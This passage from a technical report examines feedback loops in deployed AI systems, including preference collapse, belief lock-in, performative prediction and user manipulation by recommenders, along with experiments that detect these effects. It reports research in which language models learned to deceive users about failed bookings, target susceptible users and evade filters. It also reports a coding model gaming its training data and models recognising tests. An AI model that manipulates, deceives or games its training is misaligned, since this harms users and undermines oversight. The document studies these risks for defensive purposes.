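The calculation for accepted chats also applies here, with posting in place of acceptance. If people post answers of kind y at a rate w(y) and the average rate is W, each round of training multiplies that kind's share by w(y)/W, so the kind people post most eventually makes up nearly all the answers. The average posting rate rises each round by Var(w)/W, where Var(w) is the variance of the posting rates across answers. Progress towards what people like therefore depends on variety among the answers, which repeated training eventually removes.

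Suppose five kinds of answer start out equally common.

| Posting rate | Share at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.1% | 20% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1.2% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 1.3% | 20% | 26% | 18% |
| 1.4% | 20% | 55% | 78% |

The average posting rate has risen only from 1.20% to 1.37%, but one kind of answer now dominates. Keeping older text in the training set limits this dominance, as it does with accepted chats, but a small amount doesn't limit it much. If a tenth of every training set kept the original mix, the most popular kind would still settle at a share of about 55%.

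*Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2024 paper, *Self-consuming generative models with curated data provably optimize human preferences*, whose title states the general result. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The theory so far treats people's preferences as fixed. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people and learn them again, until a whole population settles on a false belief that evidence can hardly shift.

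In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which pools everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. If the AI gives each person's stated certainty a weight of λ₁ and people give the AI's a weight of λ₂, beliefs converge to the truth when

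(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1

and otherwise almost never do. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

This condition seems easy to meet because the AI adds up the certainty of all its users. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person's opinion tends to shrink as groups grow.

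They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were instructed to consult the authority and update their views accordingly, and they received no new outside evidence, so some convergence was built in.

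The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, whose users differ from those of ordinary chatbots. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in about 838,000 conversations, arranged them in a tree of topics and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. WildChat switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on three dates, and each time the trend in diversity turned downward by a statistically significant amount. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 conversations.

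### What else could make diversity fall

The method assumes that other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend must come from the new version. But a new version can also change who uses the site. Suppose 1,000 users ask about ten topics equally often, so two random questions concern different topics 90% of the time. If 250 newcomers arrive and ask about only one of those topics, the figure falls to 86%, although nobody has changed their habits or beliefs. If such newcomers started arriving gradually after the switch, the trend would bend just as it did in WildChat.

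Qiu and colleagues checked whether diversity fell only because the mix of users changed. They followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's identity. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six of their measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, and the main measure had a p-value of 0.07. The six measures partly share the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. The results make it less likely that a change in users is the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out, especially for the other 99% of users.

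Even a real change within individuals wouldn't establish the proposed loop. A new version might refuse more political questions, or be so much better at one task that people use it mainly for that. Either could change how people use the model without the model having learned anyone's beliefs. To test whether such learning plays a part, a developer would have to compare versions trained with and without recent text from users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur and recommend randomised experiments.

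### How much steering information the channel carries

Random loss carries no information about what people want. In the normal-distribution example, the spread shrinks and the centre drifts, but users' reactions affect neither. Such a loop changes later models without pushing them in any particular direction.

Selective posting carries information, but little per answer. In the example with five kinds of answer, people post about one answer in 83, a choice that could convey up to 6.4 bits (a fair coin toss conveys one). But they post the five kinds at such similar rates that each posted answer conveys only about 0.01 bits about which kind people prefer. A developer who collects a million posted answers could still measure the preference precisely, and a model trained on them could learn it.

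The reason for the preference is much harder to recover. Someone may post an answer because it solved a problem or because it was absurdly wrong, and a crawler often copies the text without the comment that would show which. By the time the next model is trained on it, the answer is also mixed with outputs from other companies' models and with text people wrote in the meantime.

Developers then choose which pages to train on. A quality filter that keeps one page in ten can convey up to 3.3 bits per page kept, hundreds of times more than posting does in the example. If the filter favours a certain tone or format, the next model may drift towards it much faster than towards what the public prefers.

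## When a system gains by changing its own inputs

Suppose the router company judges its assistant by the share of chats that end with the problem solved. The assistant can raise its score by solving more faults, or by answering hard questions so unhelpfully that customers with hard faults start phoning instead. The second way relies on auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. Such shifts can be harmless or even the purpose of the system, as in Krueger and colleagues' example of a collision alarm whose warnings prevent the crashes it predicts. A shift becomes a problem when nobody wanted it but training rewards the system for causing it.

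### Incentives a learner can miss

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score. They call it "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and "pursued" if the learner does it. For the router assistant, the incentive to drive away hard cases is present as soon as the company counts solved chats. If the developers train it only on the quality of each logged answer, the incentive stays hidden, because the training data doesn't show which answers kept customers from coming back. The assistant may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance if it is too difficult to learn which answers put people off.

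A change of training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays the same. The researchers designed a simple prediction task to find out which methods do this. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers have mean zero, and their variances are σ² for the first and 1 for the second. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

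An honest learner predicts zero for both numbers and has an expected loss of σ² + 1. A learner that predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has a higher expected loss on that number, about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but from the next step on it has no loss on the first. Exploiting the rule therefore lowers the expected loss when σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, the loss falls from 2 to about 1.25.

Ordinary training almost never produced models that exploited the rule, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error without accounting for the easier task at the next step. This adjustment pulls the second prediction back towards zero.

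The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. This selection forms an outer loop around each learner's ordinary training. If one learner's second prediction happens to drift above 0.5, its next task is easier, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it. Selection can therefore favour the exploit even though no learner has calculated its benefit. Populations trained this way often failed the test. Larger populations failed more because they contained more unusual learners, and frequent selection gave the outer loop more chances to copy them.

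### How a short-sighted learner can fail

In a second test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. The researchers trained the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it gives up reward now to improve its own situation later, which is the behaviour they wanted to keep hidden.

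Population-based training often produced cooperation, even when selection took place after every step and so had no longer a time horizon than the learners. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation was responsible and tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action from experience. Even without an outer loop, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. Cooperation then looks about as good as defection, although the difference in reward comes from the previous move.

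This failure occurred only when the researchers gave the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without these changes, it always learned to defect. Even with them, only 10 of 30 runs failed, where the 30 include the first five runs. The result is a warning that an instruction to ignore the future may not be enough, but it isn't evidence that Q-learning usually fails.

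### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. When a learner makes a sacrifice so that the next step is easier, the learner that replaces it gets the better score, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

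Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users were more likely to return if the top article interested them. Selecting recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks made them accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

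Swapping made no significant difference to these shifts. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the environment diverged, so the best recommendation in one could be a poor choice in another. The same could happen to two versions of a chatbot if each had its own users for months. Users' interests in the simulation also change regardless of what the recommender shows, so the finding concerns how much selection adds to the shift.

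### Where repeated retraining leads

Those tests examine whether a learner exploits its influence. *Performative Prediction* examines what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the previous version influenced. As before, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. It is optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk,

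PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss. This judges each model on the data that it would itself produce.

The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts the chance of heads as ½ + θX. The forecast affects the coin, whose true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so repeated retraining settles at the stable point μ/(1 − ε), whereas the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). In the table, μ and ε are both 0.2.

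| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True chance when X = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecast is exaggerated, but it makes the coin so much more predictable that the model's average error is lower than it would be with the accurate forecast.

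Retraining doesn't find this gain because each round takes the current data as given. A company could find it by accident if it ran several versions side by side, each with its own users, and kept the one with the lowest error. If the test lasted long enough for the versions' influence to show, it would compare them by their performative risk, and the company would keep the exaggerating model rather than the accurate one.

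Retraining settles at a stable point when

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data can change for a given change in the model, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than 0.1% of the original distance.

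If a model's predictions influence its data too strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose the router company publishes a forecast of whether its helpline will be busy. When the forecast is "busy", everyone stays away and the line is quiet. The company retrains on that day's data and forecasts "quiet", so everyone calls and the line is busy. The forecast keeps alternating with each retraining and is always wrong.

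When a model has only a weak influence on its data, it can gain little from that influence. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart.

These results rest on demanding assumptions. The loss must be bowl-shaped, with one minimum, and a large language model's loss as a function of its weights is not. The basic theorem also assumes that data is unlimited and that every round of retraining finds the exact best model. Even then, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates are small enough. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, an assumption that the stateful version described earlier drops.

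*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to several learners that retrain at the same time. With one learner, its condition is the same as the one above. Other researchers look for the optimal model directly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* lists several such approaches, including bandit methods, which try different models and learn from the results. These approaches use the model's influence on purpose, which is welcome when the loss measures what people want, as with the collision alarm, but not when exaggeration reduces the loss.

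### Recommenders that change their users

Reinforcement learning can reward a recommender for a whole series of recommendations, so it learns partly from how early recommendations affect later clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call user tampering "learnable" if a system can increase its expected reward by changing users' preferences. They say a system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

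In a simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own. The trained recommender first inferred which side a user was on. It then mostly showed articles from the other side for about a quarter of the session, and articles from the user's own side for the second half. One left-wing user initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing right-wing articles meant fewer clicks at first but more later. The recommender mostly showed centrist articles from the start to a centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't change.

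A much simpler system, which tried sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the most successful one, earned a similar total reward. Training therefore repeatedly produced manipulation even though it brought little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on studies of social media, but they put it into the simulation themselves. Their results show how training can use such an effect but don't measure how strong it is in real people.

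Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating these effects before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences would change under a new system. To measure unwanted change, they compared the preferences that users would develop with that system, uₜ, with "safe" preferences, such as those they would develop if the recommendations were random. If xₜ describes the item a user chooses at step t, the measure is the expected value of

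Σₜ (uₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ) · xₜ.

It is large when people enjoy what they choose only because the recommender has changed their taste.

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. By their measure, the reinforcement learning recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts. Short-sighted training can therefore remove the incentive to change people without removing the influence. The penalty also discourages harmless changes that random recommendations wouldn't have produced. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

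### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn similar behaviour. They repeatedly trained the small model Llama 3 8B on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, in four situations where they expected users' approval to be a poor guide.

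| Situation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge | Support for acting on it | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| A user considers a risky act, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience afterwards | To leave out the risks |
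| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The third situation comes closest to auto-induced distributional shift, because the advice affects what the user does and the user's experience affects a later rating. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. In the first and last situations, the model learned which single reply would please the user. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can lead models to exploit people's weaknesses than that it leads them to plan changes in their future inputs.

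In the first situation, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, but it could use clues in the users' descriptions, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot, to tell the groups apart. It still targeted the susceptible users when their descriptions no longer said that they were gullible.

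When 2% of users were susceptible, standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem, and the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them might have concluded that the examples had worked.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to nudging users to give up on booking, which is harder to detect.

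Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, language models played all the users and followed prompts about how to give feedback. Williams and colleagues argue that only a few real people would need to react this way. This is plausible, but their experiment can't show how many do. They also trained on conversations of up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns.

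### What real users approve of

In Meta's 2025 live test with real users, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn hearts. The test exposed an obvious exploit, in which the chatbot said goodbye needlessly. But an average score for helpfulness or safety could easily miss a change that affected only a few susceptible people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that users might come to believe something false, let the model make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

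In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds received a thumbs up more often than average. Training on such ratings could make these answers more common. But the subject may explain part of the difference, because people who discuss a relationship or a crisis may rate any sympathetic answer more highly than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet rate theirs.

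Ratings also depend on what has happened by the time users give them. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and soon regretted it. Ratings were below average in conversations with signs that users had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements. They were not below average when users had come to believe something false, probably because those users didn't know they had been misled. A developer who waits to see whether users regret a conversation before counting their ratings might therefore catch the first kind of harm but still miss false beliefs.

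A reward model might correct for this if it were trained on more than users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential, so it wasn't a reliable safeguard.

### Is there an outer loop in practice?

A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that a chatbot with fixed weights exploits its users, because after release no process measures how an answer changed a customer's next question and adjusts the weights accordingly. If the router assistant's poor answers drive away difficult customers, its success rate may rise, but those answers become more likely only if something compares results after users have reacted and keeps whatever scored well.

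This argument is right about learning during use, but fixed weights can contain a strategy learned in earlier training. The model that learned to target 2% of users would keep targeting new susceptible users without learning anything more. A model can also adjust within a conversation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a model with fixed weights can adapt its outputs to feedback in the context, and warns that the model could exploit a flawed reward this way. A memory system that saves rules from successful attempts, like the one in Tablan and colleagues' bank experiment, can carry such an adjustment into later conversations.

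Companies also compare and replace whole versions. Han and colleagues suggest using their model for predicting hearts to block any new version likely to receive fewer hearts, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Because they estimate the rate of hearts on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, a version can't improve its estimate by changing what people ask, but it can improve its result in a live A/B test that way.

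Even so, A/B tests are a weak outer loop compared with population-based training. Choosing between two versions conveys at most one bit, so a hundred tests a year convey at most 100 bits. This is probably far too little to build a complicated strategy from nothing, such as recognising susceptible users. It is enough to favour a difference that already exists, as in Li's email example, where the weaker model won because it attracted easier requests. OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o after a favourable A/B test, so an unwanted trait can pass such a test, although it isn't known whether changes in users' queries helped.

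Training on retention, meaning whether users come back, would be a stronger outer loop than training on heart reactions to single replies, because a user's return next week can depend on everything the model wrote this week. It would reveal an incentive to make people dependent on the chatbot, which ratings of single replies mostly hide. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention as a signal, but they found that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

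Frequent retraining can exploit users' reactions when the training rewards those reactions, but it doesn't necessarily do so, as the coin example shows. Cursor's Composer is the clearest commercial example of a model gaining by changing its own data. It issued invalid commands that kept likely failures out of the training data, though they didn't change the requests users sent.

Composer usually receives users' reactions within an hour, which leaves little time for its answers to change their habits. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before a user responds, and are adapting the training to these longer tasks. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would learn repeatedly from the same people, whose requests its earlier answers had helped to shape, an arrangement that context swapping is designed to prevent.

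## Experiments that detect and separate the channels

Suppose the router assistant solved 80% of problems in March and 68% in June, with the same weights. Customers may be asking harder questions, the help articles may have got worse, or the assistant's saved notes may be misleading it. Someone with access to the system can test these explanations by changing one input at a time, but only if the logs preserve what the model received.

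### What to log

The table lists what the company needs to record for each answer.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and servers used | A hardware fault looks like a change in users or documents |
| System prompt | The company blames the model for an edited instruction |
| Query as typed and as passed to the model | Automatic rewriting looks like a change in how people ask |
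| Text and rank of each retrieved document | Nobody can rerun the answer after someone edits the page |
| Memory read | An error from a wrong note looks like the model's own |
| Memory written, with its time and source | Nobody can trace a note to the chat that produced it |
| What the user saw, including suggestions | A suggested query looks like the user's own idea |

Server faults can change a model's answers even when the weights and prompt stay the same. Three such faults affected Claude in August and September 2025. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025).

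Standard logging formats cover most of this list. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software logs, and its *Gen AI* format has fields for the model, its settings, the system instructions, the messages and the retrieved documents. But it specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so if a page later changes, its original wording can't be recovered from the log. In June 2026 the format also had no separate fields for memory. Memory notes that the system places in the prompt would still appear in the logged messages, but newly written notes would not.

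When feedback arrives late, the company also needs the exact prompt the model answered. In *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) stored this prompt with every prediction whose outcome was still unknown. If they had rebuilt the prompt later from current memory, they would have matched the outcome to an input the model never received.

### Replaying old and new queries

A replay test reruns recorded queries under a different stored state. The company draws one random sample of opening messages from March and another from June. It runs both samples with the documents and notes that existed in March, then again with those from June. The weights, settings and system prompt stay the same. Because the same input can produce different answers, the company runs each query several times and averages the results. The numbers below are invented.

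| Problems solved | March state | June state |
|---|---|---|
| March queries | 80% | 79% |
| June queries | 74% | 68% |

Write B(q, s) for the success rate on queries from month q with the stored state from month s. The fall of 12 percentage points has three parts:

- The query effect is B(June, March) − B(March, March) = 74 − 80 = −6.
- The state effect is B(March, June) − B(March, March) = 79 − 80 = −1.
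- The interaction is B(June, June) − B(June, March) − B(March, June) + B(March, March) = 68 − 74 − 79 + 80 = −5.

An interaction of this size could arise if the company released a new router in May and an employee turned one of the assistant's wrong answers about it into a help article. Hardly anyone asked about the router in March, so the article does little harm to the answers to the March queries. Many customers asked about it in June, and the new state lowers the score on the June queries by 6 points.

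The size of each effect depends on which change comes first, as with the replayed image prompts. The company can restore its old documents but not its old customers, so the useful comparison is along the bottom row, where restoring the March state would raise the success rate from 68% to 74%. A manager who looked only at the state effect of −1 would leave the article in place.

To separate the effect of documents from that of memory, the company would vary the two independently, which makes eight cells instead of four. Memory is harder to swap than a document store because it belongs to particular people. A customer who joined in May has no March notes, and one who left in April has no June notes. The company could restrict this part of the test to customers present in both months, but the result would not cover newcomers.

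### How faithful a replay is

The main risk in a replay is unintended differences from live use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured such differences at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates after release.

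The replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the rates in this replay and the live rates had to come from the replay environment. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead changed the estimated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5, so the much larger errors came mainly from the environment. The researchers suspect the cause was sampling software that differed from the live version, which they have since corrected.

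The factor of 2.5 is a rare measurement of how much a changing mix of inputs matters in a commercial chatbot. But the conversations included earlier replies from different models, so the factor combines the effects of users' queries and those replies.

The router company can run the same check on the diagonal of its table. If replaying March queries with the March state doesn't reproduce the success rate recorded in March, the company should fix the replay before interpreting the other cells.

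Replay is hardest for agents, because their commands depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses to those commands, using about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. When the simulator had little information, the judge chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

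A conversation also carries traces of the model that wrote its earlier replies. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models estimated how likely a transcript was to come from a test rather than real use. Their estimates differed between transcripts written by Claude and those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the gap remained after the judging model had regenerated the last nine messages. The OpenAI study found that replayed conversations looked about as natural as live ones, but in that study GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. The two results are compatible and suggest that a replay with fixed weights is less exposed to this problem than one that continues another model's chats.

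Even a faithful replay has to stop before the customer's next message, because the recorded follow-up was a reaction to the original answer and nobody knows what the customer would have written after a different one. The four-cell table, like the earlier split into adaptation and composition effects, can't show whether the assistant's own answers made the June queries harder.

### A fixed set of probes

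In a cheaper test, the company runs a fixed list of questions, or probes, every day. With an empty memory and a frozen copy of the documents, the scores should change only if the model, its settings or the servers change. If the company also runs the questions through the live product, any difference between the two scores probably comes from the documents or the system prompt.

Stable probe scores don't show that live behaviour is stable, because the mix of questions in the probe set is fixed while the mix that users ask may change. In the earlier example, the assistant solved 90% of simple questions and 50% of hard ones throughout. A probe set with equal numbers of each would have scored 70% in both months, while the live success rate fell from 82% to 73.2%.

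Probes can also miss faults that arise only under particular conditions. The bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. Anthropic reports that the bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and that two unrelated changes hid it from engineers who tried to reproduce it. The system prompt line that asked for brevity also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's evaluations missed the server faults of 2025 partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

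Models can often recognise probes, and might behave differently as a result. In the OpenAI study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make the tests recognisable.

The same study gives evidence that deployed models' behaviour changes even between releases. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, so users and their questions account for only part of the variation.

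The company can therefore pair its probes with a measure of how much live queries have changed. Seegmiller and Preum used an overlap score called MAUVE, which was 0.54 between earlier and later WildChat prompts. The score averaged 0.96 for random samples of the prompts. Without such a baseline, a company could mistake sampling noise for a change.

But the overlap score doesn't measure harm. Prompts from different groups of users overlapped slightly more than prompts from different periods, at 0.61, yet models fine-tuned on the wrong group lost about twice as many comparisons as models fine-tuned on the wrong period. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because the models compared across periods shared much of their training data. Low overlap alone doesn't show that the answers have got worse, but it is a reason to replay recent queries.

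### Shuffling feedback and resetting the state

An assistant may improve after receiving feedback because of the information in the feedback, or simply because of the extra processing. Zou and Donz separated these explanations by testing both real and shuffled feedback, each with the state kept and with the state reset.

The researchers kept a small language model's weights fixed and added 12,288 adjustable numbers that alter the model's input before the main computation. An external check measured how often each of four programs failed on four examples, and the model then had to choose among the programs. The researchers used two updates to store this feedback in the adjustable numbers. In the shuffled condition, they assigned the same failure rates to the wrong programs. They then either kept the updated numbers or restored the originals, and tested the model on new inputs without showing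 it the feedback again. The table gives the expected error for one of the two ways they prepared the starting numbers.

| | State kept | State reset |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | 29.3% | 54.0% |
| Shuffled feedback | 57.7% | 54.0% |

The two reset cells are equal because a reset erases everything the feedback changed. Write R for the error in each cell. The benefit of keeping the state is

G = R(real, reset) − R(real, kept) = 54.0 − 29.3 = 24.7 points,

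and the part that depends on matching the feedback to the right programs is

D = G − [R(shuffled, reset) − R(shuffled, kept)] = 24.7 − (54.0 − 57.7) = 28.4 points.

Both are clearly positive, so the model had stored useful information from the feedback. It could have learned more, since a simple rule that picked the program with the fewest failures had an error of only 0.8%. The way the feedback reached the model also mattered. When the researchers wrote it into the prompt instead, the error was 61.8%, worse than with no feedback.

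A second experiment shows why the test needs both comparisons. The model predicted how 3,321 automated software checks in two open-source projects would end, and learned from each result when it arrived. Its prediction error was 0.181 with real feedback, 0.331 with shuffled feedback, and 0.127 when it always used its original state. Keeping the updates from real feedback therefore made the predictions worse, although the comparison with shuffled feedback alone would suggest that the feedback helped. The first update raised the error even on the results the model was learning from, and smaller updates didn't reliably help.

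These experiments involved one small model and a numerical state that few chatbots use, but the design should also work for ordinary memory. The router company could copy old chats, attach outcomes such as "solved" or "called again" to the wrong conversations, and have the memory system process them. It could then test the assistant with the resulting notes and with an empty memory store.

Shuffling can fail because it often leaves the input unchanged. In *DuoLM*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict a reader's rating of a book from up to ten earlier ratings. With the weights fixed, they either shuffled the ratings among the earlier books or removed them. Shuffling can't alter a history with one rating, or one in which a reader gave every book five stars. It changed 58% of the inputs with three earlier books and 79% of those with ten.

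| Model | Increase in error, ratings shuffled | Increase in error, ratings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-text model | 0.0042 | 0.1051 |
| Compact model, ratings read with each book's text | 0.0016 | 0.1593 |
| Compact model, ratings read separately | 0.0028 | 0.1073 |

The normal error was about 0.92 for all three. Shuffling changed about half of the inputs on average, so its effect on the changed inputs was roughly twice the figure in the table, still less than a tenth of the effect of removal. The models seem to rely more on how generous a reader is overall than on which books the reader liked. However, some of the increase in error after removal may come from the unfamiliar input, because the models had always received ratings in training.

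### Comparing what the system has stored

To find out what a session adds to memory, the company compares copies of the memory store made before and after the session. For each new or altered note, a reviewer can check who made the claim, whether anyone disputed it and whether the note records the dispute. The company then asks the assistant the same questions with each copy. PASB used a strict version of this test, erasing everything from the first chat except what the agent had saved.

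The company can attribute a change to the wrong session in this comparison, because background processes may rewrite notes hours later and combine material from several chats. It therefore also needs a copy from the following day and, as a control, a copy of a similar account that had no session in between. Identical answers don't show that the store is unchanged. Zou and Donz prove that two numerical states of the kind they used can produce the same answers now and different ones after the next piece of feedback.

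For retrieved documents, the company can track the machine-written share of the pool, of the search results and of the citations. If the share rises in the search results but not in the pool, the ranking is probably the cause. To detect a loop, the company should also keep a separate count of documents derived from its own assistant's answers, which it can find by comparing documents with its logs. This count will miss thoroughly reworded articles.

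Detectors of machine-written text introduce a different error, because their accuracy changes as models improve. If a detector flags a share h of machine-written documents and a share a of human ones, and it flags a share f overall, the true machine-written share is

(f − a) / (h − a).

Suppose a company's detector catches 85% of the machine-written documents in its store, wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones, and flags 30% of all documents. The true machine-written share is then about 31%. If newer models reduce the detection rate to 65%, the detector would flag only 24% of the same collection, and the company might think the machine-written share had fallen. It can avoid this mistake by regularly testing the detector on documents of known origin.

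These shares don't measure whether the documents affect the answers. To test that, the company can remove the suspect documents from a copy of the search index and replay the same queries.

### Withholding a feature from some users

A randomised holdout can measure how the assistant changes what people ask, which replays can't do because they hold people's questions fixed. The company chooses some users at random, withholds memory from them for several months, and compares them with everyone else. It can do the same with suggested questions or other personalisation. To study memory and suggestions together, it would form four groups, with both features, only memory, only suggestions, or neither.

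The company should randomise by user, not by conversation. If memory were on in one chat and off in the next, the user would carry habits from the first chat to the second, making the two conditions more alike. Random assignment also avoids the bias in comparing users who switched memory off themselves with users who left it on, since the two groups probably differ in other ways.

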